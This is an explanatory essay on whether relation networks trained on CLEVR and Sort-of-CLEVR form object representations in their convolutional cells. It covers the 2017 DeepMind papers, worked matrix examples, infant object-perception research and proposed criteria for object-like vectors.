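# Whether relational reasoning networks form object representations, and how to tell

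## What is a relation network, and what does it call an object?

A relation network is a component of an artificial neural network that computes an answer by comparing the items in a list two at a time. Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, introduced it in *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations*, working mainly with lists that gave one object per row from the start. Later that year, much the same team attached a relation network to an image-processing network and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) concluded that training had led the image-processing layers to produce "useful object-like representations", although neither the data nor the training target specified what an object was.

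That conclusion is easy to misread because an "object" in a relation network means one entry in the list. An entry may correspond to a thing in the picture, part of a thing, or nothing in particular.

### The pictures and the questions

The image experiments use two artificial datasets. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) presented 100,000 computer-rendered pictures with about a million questions. They built the set as a diagnostic test. Their worry was that a system trained on ordinary photographs can pick up answers from bias in the data: it may answer "snow" to a question about what covers the ground merely because people tend to ask that about snowy pictures. (The name is a nod to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact reacting to cues from its human observers.)

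Each CLEVR picture shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. A solid is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds. Some questions concern a single object, such as what size the brown sphere is. Others need a comparison, such as whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. Two solids in one scene can be of the same kind, and a question can then single out one of them only by its position. If the program that generates the scenes chooses attributes uniformly and independently, about 38% of ten-object scenes contain at least one such pair.

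CLEVR does not separate relational from non-relational questions, so Santoro and colleagues made a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, that does. It has 10,000 images of 75×75 pixels, each with six flat shapes, squares or circles, in six different colours. Every image comes with ten non-relational questions (what shape is the grey object?) and ten relational ones (what shape is the object farthest from the grey one?). Eleven binary digits encode each question, so the network does not have to parse English. Each colour occurs only once per image, so colour alone identifies an object, and a network could score full marks without distinguishing two objects that look alike.

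### From a picture to a list of vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. For example, a vector could describe a ball with two numbers for its coordinates and three for its colour, which would be easy to read. The individual numbers in a trained network's vectors rarely have such an obvious meaning, so it takes work to find out what a vector encodes.

A layer is one step of computation. It multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds the products, usually applies a simple function such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network, every output of a layer depends on every input to that layer.

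A convolutional layer slides a small window, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values inside the window at each stop. It uses the same weights at every stop, so it needs fewer of them, and a kernel that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the image. Each kernel produces one grid of numbers, so a layer with 24 kernels produces 24 grids, called channels, which are stacked to form a feature map. The 24 numbers at a single grid position form a vector, called a cell, that describes one region of the image.

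The network that Santoro and colleagues used for CLEVR shrinks each picture to 128×128 pixels and passes it through four convolutional layers. Each layer has 24 kernels of 3×3 and a stride of 2, so the window moves two places at a time and the grid's height and width halve. The grid's side shrinks from 128 to 64, 32, 16 and then 8, which leaves 64 cells of 24 numbers each. The 2017 paper does not state the 8×8 size, but *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018) does. That paper is by Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included several of the same people.

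The figure depends on padding, which adds a border to each grid so that the window can be centred on the edge. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rebuilt the model for *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* because the original code was not public, and they used no padding. By the same arithmetic, their grid is 7×7, with 49 cells. Two experiments described as using the CLEVR relation network may therefore differ in what their cells cover.

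With these kernels and strides, each final cell depends on a window of 31×31 pixels, and the centres of neighbouring windows are 16 pixels apart, so the windows overlap heavily. Arras and colleagues also measured the objects their simple questions are about. At the 128×128 resolution, small objects average 189 pixels and large ones 679. Dividing the picture into 64 equal squares gives 256 pixels per square. Because the grid is in the same place for every picture, a small object can fit into one square or straddle four, depending on its position, and a large one nearly always extends into neighbouring squares.

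### The equation

With the list in hand, the relation network computes

$$\mathrm{RN}(O)=f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j,q)\Big)$$

where $O$ is the list of vectors $o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n$, $q$ is a vector that stands for the question, and $f$ and $g$ are both MLPs.

The function $g$ takes two items and the question and returns a vector, which Santoro and colleagues call a "relation". The same $g$, with the same weights, handles every pair. Raposo and colleagues explain the choice by comparing it with two alternatives. A single function that received the whole list would have to learn which numbers belong to which item. A function that processed each item alone would make relations hard to compute, because whether one animal is predator or prey to another depends on how their sizes compare. A function that receives a pair can compare the two items directly. An ordinary MLP that received all $n$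 items at once would also have to learn the same comparison $n^2$ times, once for each pair of places in the list, whereas the relation network learns it once and applies it $n^2$ times.

The vector $q$ represents the question. For CLEVR, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads words one at a time and updates a vector after each) encodes the question as 128 numbers, which the model attaches to every pair of objects. If the question is about a large sphere, the relation between two small cubes is probably irrelevant, and $g$ can produce an output for that pair that doesn't affect the answer.

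The network then adds up all the vectors that $g$ has produced, element by element. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the sum loses the information that a cell's position in the feature map gives about where in the picture it comes from. The model therefore tags each cell with its coordinates before pairing, so that $g$ can use them to compute relations such as "left of" or "farthest from". The sum also doesn't show which pair contributed what, except to the extent that $g$'s output encodes it.

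Finally $f$ takes the total and returns a score for each possible answer, which a standard formula converts into probabilities.

For 64 cells, the sum has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, because it counts each pair in both orders and also pairs every cell with itself. In the CLEVR model, $g$ has four layers of 256 units, so the sum adds 4,096 vectors of 256 numbers into one vector of the same size, from which $f$ computes the answer. Most of the terms have little to do with any given question. Ten solids form only 100 ordered pairs, including self-pairs, so if each solid had exactly one cell to itself, under 3% of the terms would compare a solid with a solid. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) raises the concern that irrelevant pairs are more likely to obscure the helpful ones as the number of pairs grows.

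### What counts as an "object"

Santoro and colleagues treat each tagged cell as an object, but they say that an "object" might be background, one physical thing, a texture, or several things together. They present this as an advantage because the network can learn whatever kind of object works. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) repeats the point in its description of the model.

In the paper's other experiments, "object" refers to different things. One version of the CLEVR task replaces the picture with a table in which each row lists the position, colour, shape, material and size of one solid. Each item in this list does represent an object, because the people who prepared the table gave each solid its own row. In a text-only task, the items are sentences. The equation is the same in all these cases and works on any list of vectors, so calling a relation network's inputs "objects"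 is no evidence about what the cells of an image model contain.

*Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) describes two stages. A perceptual stage turns the raw input into a set of vectors intended to correspond to entities, and a reasoning stage computes the answer from that set. In the table version, a person has already done the work of the perceptual stage. In the image version, the convolutional layers do it, and the hope is that they learn to do it well because the reasoning stage depends on their output.

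### What the training supervises

All the parts of the image model learn together, from scratch, on CLEVR's 70,000 training pictures and roughly 700,000 questions. For each question, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. The training error, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. It is about 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and close to zero if it is 0.99. An algorithm then works backwards from the error through $f$, the sum and $g$ to the convolutional kernels and the question reader, and calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would reduce the error.

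The relation network is trained only on the answers to questions. CLEVR also provides the position of every object and the sequence of steps that solves each question, but the training uses neither. No term in the loss rewards a cell for representing one whole object or penalises two cells for sharing one, so any object representations that form in the cells do so because they help the network answer questions.

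The objects of a relation network are "unsupervised" only in the narrow sense that nobody supplied labels for objects or for any other internal representation. In machine learning, unsupervised training usually involves no labels at all, but here every question has a label. The questions also carry a good deal of information about objects. To say what size the brown sphere is, a network has to use "brown" and "sphere" together in some way, and training adjusts the weights using hundreds of thousands of such questions.

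There is a reasonable argument that training should push the cells towards representing objects. Huang and colleagues point out that if each vector in the set holds one entity, the reasoning stage only has to learn how two vectors relate, whereas an entity spread over several vectors calls for a more complicated rule. Cells that each held one object would therefore give $g$ a simpler rule to learn, and the error signal flows through $g$ to the layers that fill the cells. However, the grid is fixed, so the convolutional layers can change what a cell encodes about its window but cannot move the window to where the object is. I think the argument is only a reason to look for objects in the cells.

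### Vision transformers

Most of the recent tests use a different architecture, the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (24 in the "Large" version). In each layer, an operation called attention scores how well each patch's vector matches every other patch's, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix information from the other patches into each one. Like a relation network, the transformer works on all pairs, but it does so again in every layer. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained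 Vision Transformers?* that information moves between patches only through attention, so any grouping of patches into objects must happen through attention too.

Vision transformers also learn differently. They do poorly on modest amounts of data, so researchers first pretrain them on a very large collection of images, then adapt or examine them. The pretraining task may be to name the main object in a photograph (ImageNet labels), to match images with captions (CLIP), to fill in hidden patches (MAE), or to produce consistent descriptions of altered views of the same image without labels (DINO). In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled DINO to seven billion weights. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) further trained pretrained models to judge whether two shapes are the same. Li and colleagues left the pretrained weights unchanged and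 trained a small classifier to predict object membership from the patch vectors, as did Singal (2026) in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. Object representations found in such a model may come from the pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about what a relation network can learn from answers alone.

The 2017 phrase "useful object-like representations" combines two properties, but a representation can be useful without being object-like. The CLEVR model answered 95.5% of the test questions correctly, so its cells were useful. But a cell that held half a cube and a strip of grey floor could also be useful, provided that $g$ and $f$ had learned to work with it. The model's accuracy therefore leaves open whether objects form inside a network that learns only from answers, and how one would know if they did.

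## What did the original experiments show?

Santoro and colleagues reported that the relation network scored 95.5% on CLEVR. The best comparable earlier model had scored 68.5%, and people scored 92.6% on the same sort of questions. The claim about objects came from these scores.

### Scores from pictures and from tables

The earlier model used stacked attention, which weights each position of the feature map by how well it matches the question, adds up the weighted vectors, and repeats the weighting using the result. This model correctly answered 85.3% of questions about an attribute of one object, but only 52.3% of questions about whether two objects shared an attribute, where guessing would give about 50%. The relation network scored 97.9% and 97.1% on the same two kinds of question, so the gain was larger on comparisons.

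Some of the gap came from training rather than architecture. Santoro and colleagues also built their own stacked-attention model, tuned its settings and trained all its parts together. It reached 76.6%, which reduces the relation network's lead from 27 points to about 19.

The relation network scored 96.4% on the version of CLEVR that replaces each picture with a table of its objects and their attributes. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring what the convolutional layers contribute. The network missed 3.6% of the questions even when it was given the true attributes and couldn't misperceive anything, while the image version missed 4.5%. If the two versions fail on roughly the same questions, perception accounts for only about one in five of the image version's errors. The similar scores also make the claim about objects plausible, because the network does nearly as well from pixels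 as it does when it is given the objects directly.

On Sort-of-CLEVR, the relation network scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. A network with an ordinary MLP on top of its convolutional layers did as well on the non-relational questions but levelled off at 63% on the relational ones. This is good evidence that comparing items in pairs helps, but weak evidence about what the cells contain. The MLP version's success on non-relational questions means that its convolutional layers also passed on colour and shape in a usable form, so the difference of 31 points or more on relational questions could come entirely from how each network processes the cells afterwards.

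The paper's remaining experiments have no bearing on whether object representations form, because people prepared the relation network's list of inputs. In bAbI, a set of short stories with questions, each entry was a sentence, and the network scored above 95% on 18 of the 20 tasks. In two tasks about simulated balls on springs, each entry was the recorded motion of one ball, and the network scored 93% and 95%.

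CLEVR has since become easy. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, measured 97.4% accuracy on 500 of its questions for a general vision-language model with three billion parameters and no further training. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, list two systems trained on the dataset at 99.5% and 99.7%. The 99.7% system, described in *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024), outscores the relation network but doesn't have to discover objects, because a separate detector draws a box around each one and supplies one vector per box.

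### How the claim follows from the scores

The phrase "object-like representations" comes from the paper's discussion, where Santoro and colleagues interpret their results. They report no measurement of the cells themselves. They reason roughly that, because the relation network compares the entries of a list and correctly answers nearly all the questions about relations between objects, the entries must have become something like objects. This assumes that the network could not have answered from entries of some other kind, and the accuracy figures don't test that assumption.

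DeepMind's announcement, *A neural approach to relational reasoning* (2017), put the claim more strongly, saying that nobody tells the network what counts as an object and that it "must figure it out for itself". It then described the network as pairing the representations of these objects, such as the sphere and the cube. But the model DeepMind built pairs cells, and the experiment did not measure whether any cell represents the sphere. Direct tests of the cells came only later.

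The reviewers at NIPS, the conference that published the paper by Santoro and colleagues, did not ask whether a cell holds an object. They praised the method's accuracy and simplicity. One reviewer suspected that a small convolutional network trained on CLEVR simply suits artificial pictures better than VGG, the large network for photographs that supplied the features in earlier work. This reviewer asked how the relation network would do with VGG's features, which would have been a fairer comparison, and whether the coordinates attached to each cell were crucial. Another saw in the list of failures that the model had trouble with questions that chain several relations, and asked for a test on real photographs.

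### Unscrambling a table

Raposo and colleagues had already looked for objects inside a network that worked on tables instead of pictures. Each table describes a scene of 16 objects, four of each type, and each row gives one object's position, colour, size and shape. A program generates the scene from a graph that shows which types depend on which. For example, if orange squares depend on blue squares for their position, the program scatters the blue squares at random and then puts each orange square near a blue one.

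The network has to infer the graph from the scene. Its training target is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which types depend on which others. A blue square's coordinates are random, so no single row is enough to infer the graph. Each scene also has the same number of objects of each type, so the network can't use counts to guess, for example, that chairs depend on tables because there are more chairs.

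With the tables in their proper order, relation networks reached a cross-entropy of about 0.01 on new scenes after 200,000 training steps, while MLPs of similar size were still above 0.2 after a million. A relation network trained on 490 graphs could also identify ten graphs absent from its training data, which suggests that it had learned individual dependencies and could recombine them.

The researchers then destroyed the order. They wrote the table of $m$ objects and $n$ features as one long vector $x$ of $mn$ numbers and multiplied it by a permutation matrix $B$, which shuffles the numbers. They picked the shuffle at random but used the same one for every scene. Between the shuffled vector and the relation network they put a single linear layer, a matrix $U$ of adjustable weights. They cut its output back into $m$ rows of $n$ numbers, and the relation network treated each row as an object.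 The layer's output is

$$y = U(Bx) = (UB)\,x.$$

Training adjusted $U$ and the relation network together, using only the error in the predicted graph. The target did not specify which numbers belonged to the same object.

The researchers knew $B$, so they could multiply it by the learned $U$ and see where each output number came from. The entry of $UB$ in row $r$ and column $c$ is the weight of original number $c$ in output number $r$. Each $n \times n$ block of $UB$ shows how much one output row takes from one true object, so for 16 objects there are 256 blocks. If each output row draws on exactly one object and no two rows share an object, 16 blocks contain nonzero weights and the other 240 contain only zeros.

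Raposo and colleagues saw a block structure of this kind emerge gradually during training. The layer had sorted the shuffled numbers back into objects, but the objects came out in a different order, and the features within each object were not in their original places.

### A case with two objects

A small example shows why the order stays free. Let object P have position 2 and size 5, and let object Q have position 7 and size 1, so that $x = (2, 5, 7, 1)$. Take the shuffle

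$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Bx=(1,2,7,5).$$

Cutting this into rows without unscrambling it gives $(1,2)$ and $(7,5)$. The first row combines Q's size with P's position, and the second combines Q's position with P's size.

The obvious remedy is to choose $U$ so that it reverses the shuffle. Then $UB$ is the identity matrix and the rows are $(2,5)$ and $(7,1)$ again. But another $U$ serves the relation network equally well:

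$$UB=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&-1\\1&1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (UB)x=(8,6,7,-3).$$

The first row is now $(8,6)$, the sum and difference of Q's two features. The second row, $(7,-3)$, is the sum and difference of P's. Each row depends on only one object, so the matrix has two filled blocks and two empty ones, but the filled blocks are off the diagonal because P and Q have changed places.

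The swap makes no difference to the relation network, because its sum is the same in any order.

The mixing inside the rows does no harm either, because $g$ starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs. Half the sum of a row's two numbers recovers the position, which is $(8+6)/2 = 7$ for Q and $(7-3)/2 = 2$ for P. Half the difference recovers the size. Training can build these weights into $g$, so nothing pushes $U$ towards separate, labelled features.

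The one limit on this freedom is that the function $g$ applies the same weights to every row, so a mixture that $g$ can undo in one row is convenient only if the other rows use the same mixture. A layer that stored sums and differences for Q and the plain features for P would still produce a clean pattern of blocks, but $g$ would have to handle both codes with the same weights.

### How much the blocks prove

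The blocks are direct evidence about an internal layer, and they show that an error signal about relations can be enough to sort features by object. But the setting was very favourable, because the researchers fixed the number of output rows at the true number of objects and the width of each row at the true number of features. A layer that keeps all the information therefore has room for only one object's worth of numbers per row. Setting up the rows this way for a picture would require knowing how many objects the picture contains.

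The scrambling was also mild. Raposo and colleagues chose a permutation because it loses no information and a linear layer can reverse it. More importantly, the permutation was the same for every scene. If the 37th number was the size of the fifth object in one scene, it was the size of the fifth object in all of them, so $U$ could learn a single rearrangement without having to group the features anew for each scene. Pictures do require a new grouping each time, because the same pixel can belong to a cube in one picture and to the floor in the next, and a near object can hide part of a far one.

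The published matrices come from one training run, which the paper describes as an example. The researchers judged the structure by eye and gave no score for how much weight fell outside the blocks, so it's hard to say how clean or repeatable the separation was. The training target, a grid of relations between object types, also contained more information than an answer such as "cube" or "yes". On unscrambled tables, training on a plain class label worked about as well, with 97% accuracy, but the paper does not show the blocks for a network trained that way.

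### The version with pictures

Raposo and colleagues then replaced the shuffled tables with 32×32-pixel pictures drawn from 100 different graphs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) first processed the pictures. A VAE has one network that compresses a picture into a short code and another that reconstructs the picture from the code. A linear layer expanded the code into rows, which the relation network processed as before.

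The VAE and the relation network trained at the same time, but the researchers stopped the relation network's error signal from reaching the VAE. The VAE's code was therefore trained only for reconstruction, and the linear layer had to do any sorting into objects that the relation network needed. In the CLEVR model, by contrast, the error signal reaches the convolutional layers and is claimed to reshape them.

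For this version, the paper reports only how well the network classified scenes. There was no matrix like $UB$ to examine, because no known shuffle connected the VAE's code to a table of objects. The authors concede that the VAE's code may in principle already separate the objects and even contain information about their relations.

The network's good performance does not show whether the linear layer's rows held one object each. A linear layer can only add up the numbers of the code in fixed proportions, the same for every picture. If its rows did hold one object each, the code must already have carried each object's features in a form that fixed sums could extract. The VAE would then have mostly separated the objects without any training signal from the relation network. If the code did not carry the features in that form, the network classified the scenes from rows that were not objects.

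### Why pairing should favour whole objects

Behind both papers stands an argument that does not depend on any one experiment. Raposo and colleagues describe the relation network as a bottleneck: it can work only with what its pairwise comparisons let through, so the layers before it should learn to supply items that are worth comparing. Three objects are enough to show how this works. (With two, a single pair of rows contains every number in the scene, however badly the rows mix them.)

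Suppose P, Q and R each have a position and a colour, and the task is to find out whether red things lie near blue things. To judge P and Q, the network needs both positions and both colours together. If each object has its own row, every pair of different rows supplies exactly those four numbers. Now suppose the rows are out of step:

| Row | Position of | Colour of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q |
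| 2 | Q | R |
| 3 | R | P |

The four numbers about P and Q are now spread over all three rows, and $g$ takes only two rows at a time, so no single comparison can show that a red thing is near a blue one.

Sharing $g$ across all pairs makes the problem worse. When $g$ receives rows 1 and 2, the colour in its first input goes with the position in its second, since both belong to Q. When it receives rows 1 and 3, the position in its first input goes with the colour in its second, since both belong to P. $g$ would have to apply opposite rules with the same weights, and the input doesn't indicate which rule applies. With one object per row, a single rule fits every pair.

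The function $f$ can't easily correct for this afterwards, because it receives only the total. Having one object per row avoids all these problems, and training should tend towards that arrangement because it reduces the error.

If this explanation is right, the blocks should disappear when an ordinary MLP replaces the relation network. An MLP's first layer multiplies all its inputs by one large weight matrix, which can compensate for any rearrangement that $U$ makes, so the MLP would gain nothing from having objects in separate rows. Raposo and colleagues compare the two architectures' accuracy on tidy tables but do not report $UB$ for an MLP, so the link between the pairing and the blocks remains a reasonable inference.

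The argument is also weaker for the CLEVR model than for the table experiment. In the table experiment, $g$ could identify rows only by their contents. In the CLEVR model, every cell includes its coordinates, so $g$ can learn rules that depend on location, for example that two neighbouring cells with the same colour are probably parts of one solid. This makes a solid spread over several cells much less of a problem.

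The 64 cells also have ample room, with 1,536 numbers in total for at most ten solids with a handful of attributes each. The convolutional layers can encode the same solid in several cells, or a fragment of it in each, and still leave enough room for the others.

CLEVR's questions give another reason for doubt. Many involve three or more objects, such as a question about the small thing that is in front of one solid and behind another. Since $g$ compares only two cells at a time, no single comparison can answer such a question, even if every solid has its own cell. The network must combine the results of several comparisons in the sum and in $f$. The reviewer was right that it has some trouble with these chains, but at 95.5% accuracy overall it must answer most of them correctly. If the network can combine facts about three solids from separate comparisons, it may also be able to combine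 three fragments of one solid, in which case training puts little pressure on it to keep the solid in one cell.

Raposo and colleagues expected the "objects" that the pressure would produce to be flexible, and allowed that one might be spread out in space or consist of several unconnected things.

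## What must a representation do to count as object-like?

If an "object" can be spread out in space or consist of several unconnected things, as Raposo and colleagues allowed, nearly anything inside a network counts as one. A useful test needs a definition that excludes some vectors. Psychologists have worked towards such a definition for decades by studying how people, especially babies, divide what they see into things.

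### How infants divide a scene

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, describes experiments with infants too young to know what most objects look like. In one, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once they lost interest, the experimenters showed them, in turn, a complete rod and two short pieces with a gap between them. Babies who have lost interest in one display tend to look longer at another if it seems different to them. If the rod's two ends had been moving together, the babies looked longer at the pieces, so they had probably taken the rod for one connected thing. If the rod had been still, they looked at both displays equally.

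Babies took the moving ends for one object even when the ends differed in colour and texture. Three-month-olds also took two motionless, touching objects for a single unit, despite differences in colour, texture and shape that adults use to tell them apart.

Spelke accounts for these results with four principles. The points of one object are connected and stay connected as it moves (cohesion). Two objects have a gap between them, or a gap opens when they move (boundedness). Objects keep their shape in motion where the scene allows that interpretation (rigidity). Things that don't touch move independently, so parts that move together are probably joined (no action at a distance). Spelke (1994) regroups the list as cohesion, continuity and contact. The principles don't settle some cases. For example, a horse and its rider touch and move together, so a perceiver has to know about horses to find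 the boundary.

A network trained on CLEVR can't learn objects this way, because CLEVR contains only still images. But the experiments show that perceiving an object requires treating its parts as one thing, separating it from its neighbours, and following it when it moves or disappears from view.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992), in *The Reviewing of Object Files*, proposed a mechanism for the last of these. They suggested that the visual system opens a temporary record, called an "object file", for each thing a person attends to. The file tracks the thing's position and features, and it remains the same file when the features change. For example, onlookers who take something in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman still see it as one thing. In their experiments, two letters appeared briefly in two frames and vanished, and the frames moved. A letter then appeared in one frame,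 and people named it slightly faster if that frame, rather than the other, had held it before. They had seen both letters equally recently, so the advantage must come from a link between a letter and a particular frame.

### Binding

A neural network needs a similar link between features and objects. Suppose one unit responds to red, one to green, one to apples and one to pears. A red apple and a green pear activate all four units, and so do a green apple and a red pear. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber use this example in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) to explain what neuroscientists call the superposition catastrophe, in which the network represents every feature in the scene but not which features belong together.

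Greff and colleagues say that each object should have its own representation, in the same format as the others, so that a comparison learned on one pair of objects works on any pair. If a network instead gave each of CLEVR's 96 kinds of solid its own unit, it would have to learn separately, for each of the 4,560 pairs of different kinds, whether the two match in colour.

The cells of a relation network are partly object-like. The shared weights of convolution give them a common format, and the grid keeps them separate. However, as Greff and colleagues point out, the grid separates places rather than objects. A moving object may pass from one vector to another, and the scheme works best for well-separated objects that roughly match the size of a cell's window.

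### Six criteria

These studies suggest six things to ask of a vector that is supposed to stand for an object.

| Criterion | What it requires | A picture that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The vector carries the features of the whole object, including parts outside its own square | A mug whose handle lies in the next square; a half-hidden ball |
| One object per vector | It carries no other object's features | A crowd |
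| Binding | The network keeps track of which features belong together | A red cube and a green ball, then the same with colours exchanged |
| Individuation | Two objects that look alike have two records | Two identical cars |
| Stability | The object's record survives a move | A car that crosses from one square to the next |
| Editability | Changing one object's record leaves the others alone | One of the two identical cars, repainted |

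Representing the half-hidden ball takes more than representing the mug. The mug's handle is visible, and a cell centred on the mug may well receive its pixels because the windows of neighbouring cells overlap, whereas the hidden half of the ball has no pixels. A vector with good coverage would still encode "ball" and the full diameter, while a record of the visible surface would encode a crescent. Greff and colleagues give a reason to expect this of an object representation, which is that the parts of an object predict one another much better than its surroundings predict them. For example, people can fill in the covered part of a balloon from the part they see, but they can't infer a completely hidden balloon from the surrounding forest.

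If every vector holds exactly one object, the network needs no separate mechanism for binding, since any colour and shape in the same vector belong to the same object. But a network could also bind features by spreading a car over ten vectors and marking each with the object it belongs to. Greff and colleagues describe several schemes of this type, including one from neuroscience in which the neurons for one object's features fire in sync. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues more generally that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. A network whose vectors fail the one-object criterion may therefore still represent objects somewhere. The failure would still matter for the 2017 claim, because Santoro and colleagues treated the individual cells as objects.

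The network needs a separate record for each of the two identical cars, so a vector that correctly encodes "red car" is not enough. In a still picture, only position can distinguish the cars. The relation network has an advantage here because every cell comes with its coordinates. In a video, position is no longer enough because objects can move. Greff and colleagues mention the game in which someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and shuffles them. The player has to follow one cup as its position changes and can't use its appearance to identify it.

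In a convolutional network, a test of stability should move the object by a distance that is not a whole number of grid cells. Neighbouring windows in the CLEVR model are 16 pixels apart, so if an object on a plain background moves by exactly 16 pixels, convolution guarantees that the same numbers appear one cell further along (except near the border), whatever they encode. A move of 8 pixels changes how the object falls across the grid, so the numbers may change, but the object's colour, size and shape should remain just as easy to recover.

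If a representation must keep objects separate, each object should also be editable on its own. Greff and colleagues want an object's features to behave as a unit that doesn't interfere with other units. If someone changes the network's representation of the left car from red to blue, its answers about that car's colour should change, but its answers about the car's size and about the right car should not. Researchers make such changes, called interventions, in real networks.

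A vector can meet some of these criteria and miss others, so "object-like" is a matter of degree. Perfection is too strict a standard, because human object perception and memory are limited too. Three-month-old infants fail to separate two touching objects, and Greff and colleagues cite estimates that human working memory holds only about three to nine objects at once.

### The unit depends on the task

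Whether a vector for "many people in dark coats" represents one object or thirty depends on what counts as an object. Huang and colleagues argue against fixing this in advance, because a crowd is a single object for one task, many objects for another, and background for a third. Greff and colleagues make the same point with a stack of chairs, which is one object to someone carrying it next door and several to someone counting the chairs, while someone repairing a chair may need to think about its legs.

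This view of objects is sensible, but it can make claims about them impossible to test. Suppose a cell turns out to represent only the handle of a mug. A researcher who picks the unit afterwards can declare the handle an object and the test a success. Researchers have to choose the unit before the test, and they should base it on the task. This is easy with CLEVR because its questions are about solids, never about one face of a cube or a heap of cubes. If the network does well with some other unit, we learn something interesting about useful representations, but the network has not discovered the objects that the questions are about.

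### The same answers from a different code

Even 100% accuracy can't show that a network meets these criteria, because we can change a trained network's internal code without changing its answers.

Take a relation network and insert a step that multiplies every cell $o_i$ by the same invertible matrix $A$, which means a matrix whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, can undo. Then replace $g$ with a function $g'$ that undoes it:

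$$g'(u,v,q)=g(A^{-1}u,\;A^{-1}v,\;q).$$

For every pair of cells, $g'(Ao_i,Ao_j,q)=g(o_i,o_j,q)$. The sum is therefore the same, and so is the answer.

The shuffled table with two objects was a small case of this. Each row held the sum and difference of an object's features, and the first layer of $g$ could recover the originals. That layer can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its weights here too.

The two networks give the same answer to every possible question about every possible picture, so a harder test would not distinguish them. They differ in the format of their representations. Greff and colleagues would like representations to be disentangled, with separate numbers for separate properties, and accuracy does not measure whether they are.

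This argument is limited because $A$ mixes numbers only within a cell, so $Ao_i$ holds the same whole or partial object as $o_i$. None of the six criteria depends on which number encodes what, so multiplying by $A$ doesn't change whether a representation meets them. Showing that accuracy also doesn't determine how the objects are divided among the cells requires another construction.

### Counting without objects

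One of the relational questions in Sort-of-CLEVR is how many objects have the same shape as, for example, the green one. A relation network can answer this correctly even when none of the cells it uses holds a whole object.

Let the cells divide the picture into squares that don't overlap. For each colour and shape, a cell records what fraction of that object's area falls in its square. With six colours and two shapes, this takes twelve numbers. Here is a picture with a green circle, a blue circle and a red square, in which every object straddles a border:

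| Cell | Green circle | Blue circle | Red square | All circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

For each pair of cells, let $g$ multiply the amount of green circle in one by the amount of any circle in the other. Pairing the green circle with itself gives

$$0.6\times0.6+0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=1,$$

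and pairing it with the blue circle gives

$$0.6\times0.3+0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3+0.4\times0.7=1.$$

The total is 2, which is the number of circles. (It includes the green one, and $f$ can subtract 1 if the question is about the others.)

This works for any picture of this kind. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the amounts of green circle and green square in cell $i$, and $c_j$ and $s_j$ for the amounts of all circles and all squares in cell $j$. Then

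$$\sum_{i,j}(a_ic_j+b_is_j)=\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)+\Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j s_j\Big).$$

The fractions of each object add up to 1 however the grid divides it. The right-hand side is $1\times(\text{number of circles})+0$ if the green object is a circle, and the number of squares if it is a square.

An MLP can only approximate multiplication, but the approximation needn't be perfect, since $f$ can round the total to the nearest whole number. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on this dataset had 25 cells and therefore 625 pairs, so an average error below 0.0008 per pair would be small enough. In an easier solution, $g$ could pass on the amounts in its two cells, and $f$ could work out the shape of the green object from the totals and pick the matching count. The network would then not be comparing anything in pairs.

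The cells in this construction fail several criteria. Cell 1 covers 0.6 of a circle, and cell 2 mixes a circle with a square. They also fail at individuation, because two half-visible green circles would give the same total as one whole green circle. This ambiguity never matters in Sort-of-CLEVR, where each colour occurs once.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in practice. Their relation network answered every counting question correctly, but pictures they reconstructed from its cells suggested that it had split objects across several cells. Although we don't know whether it counted by adding up fractions of objects, its perfect score didn't show what the cells held.

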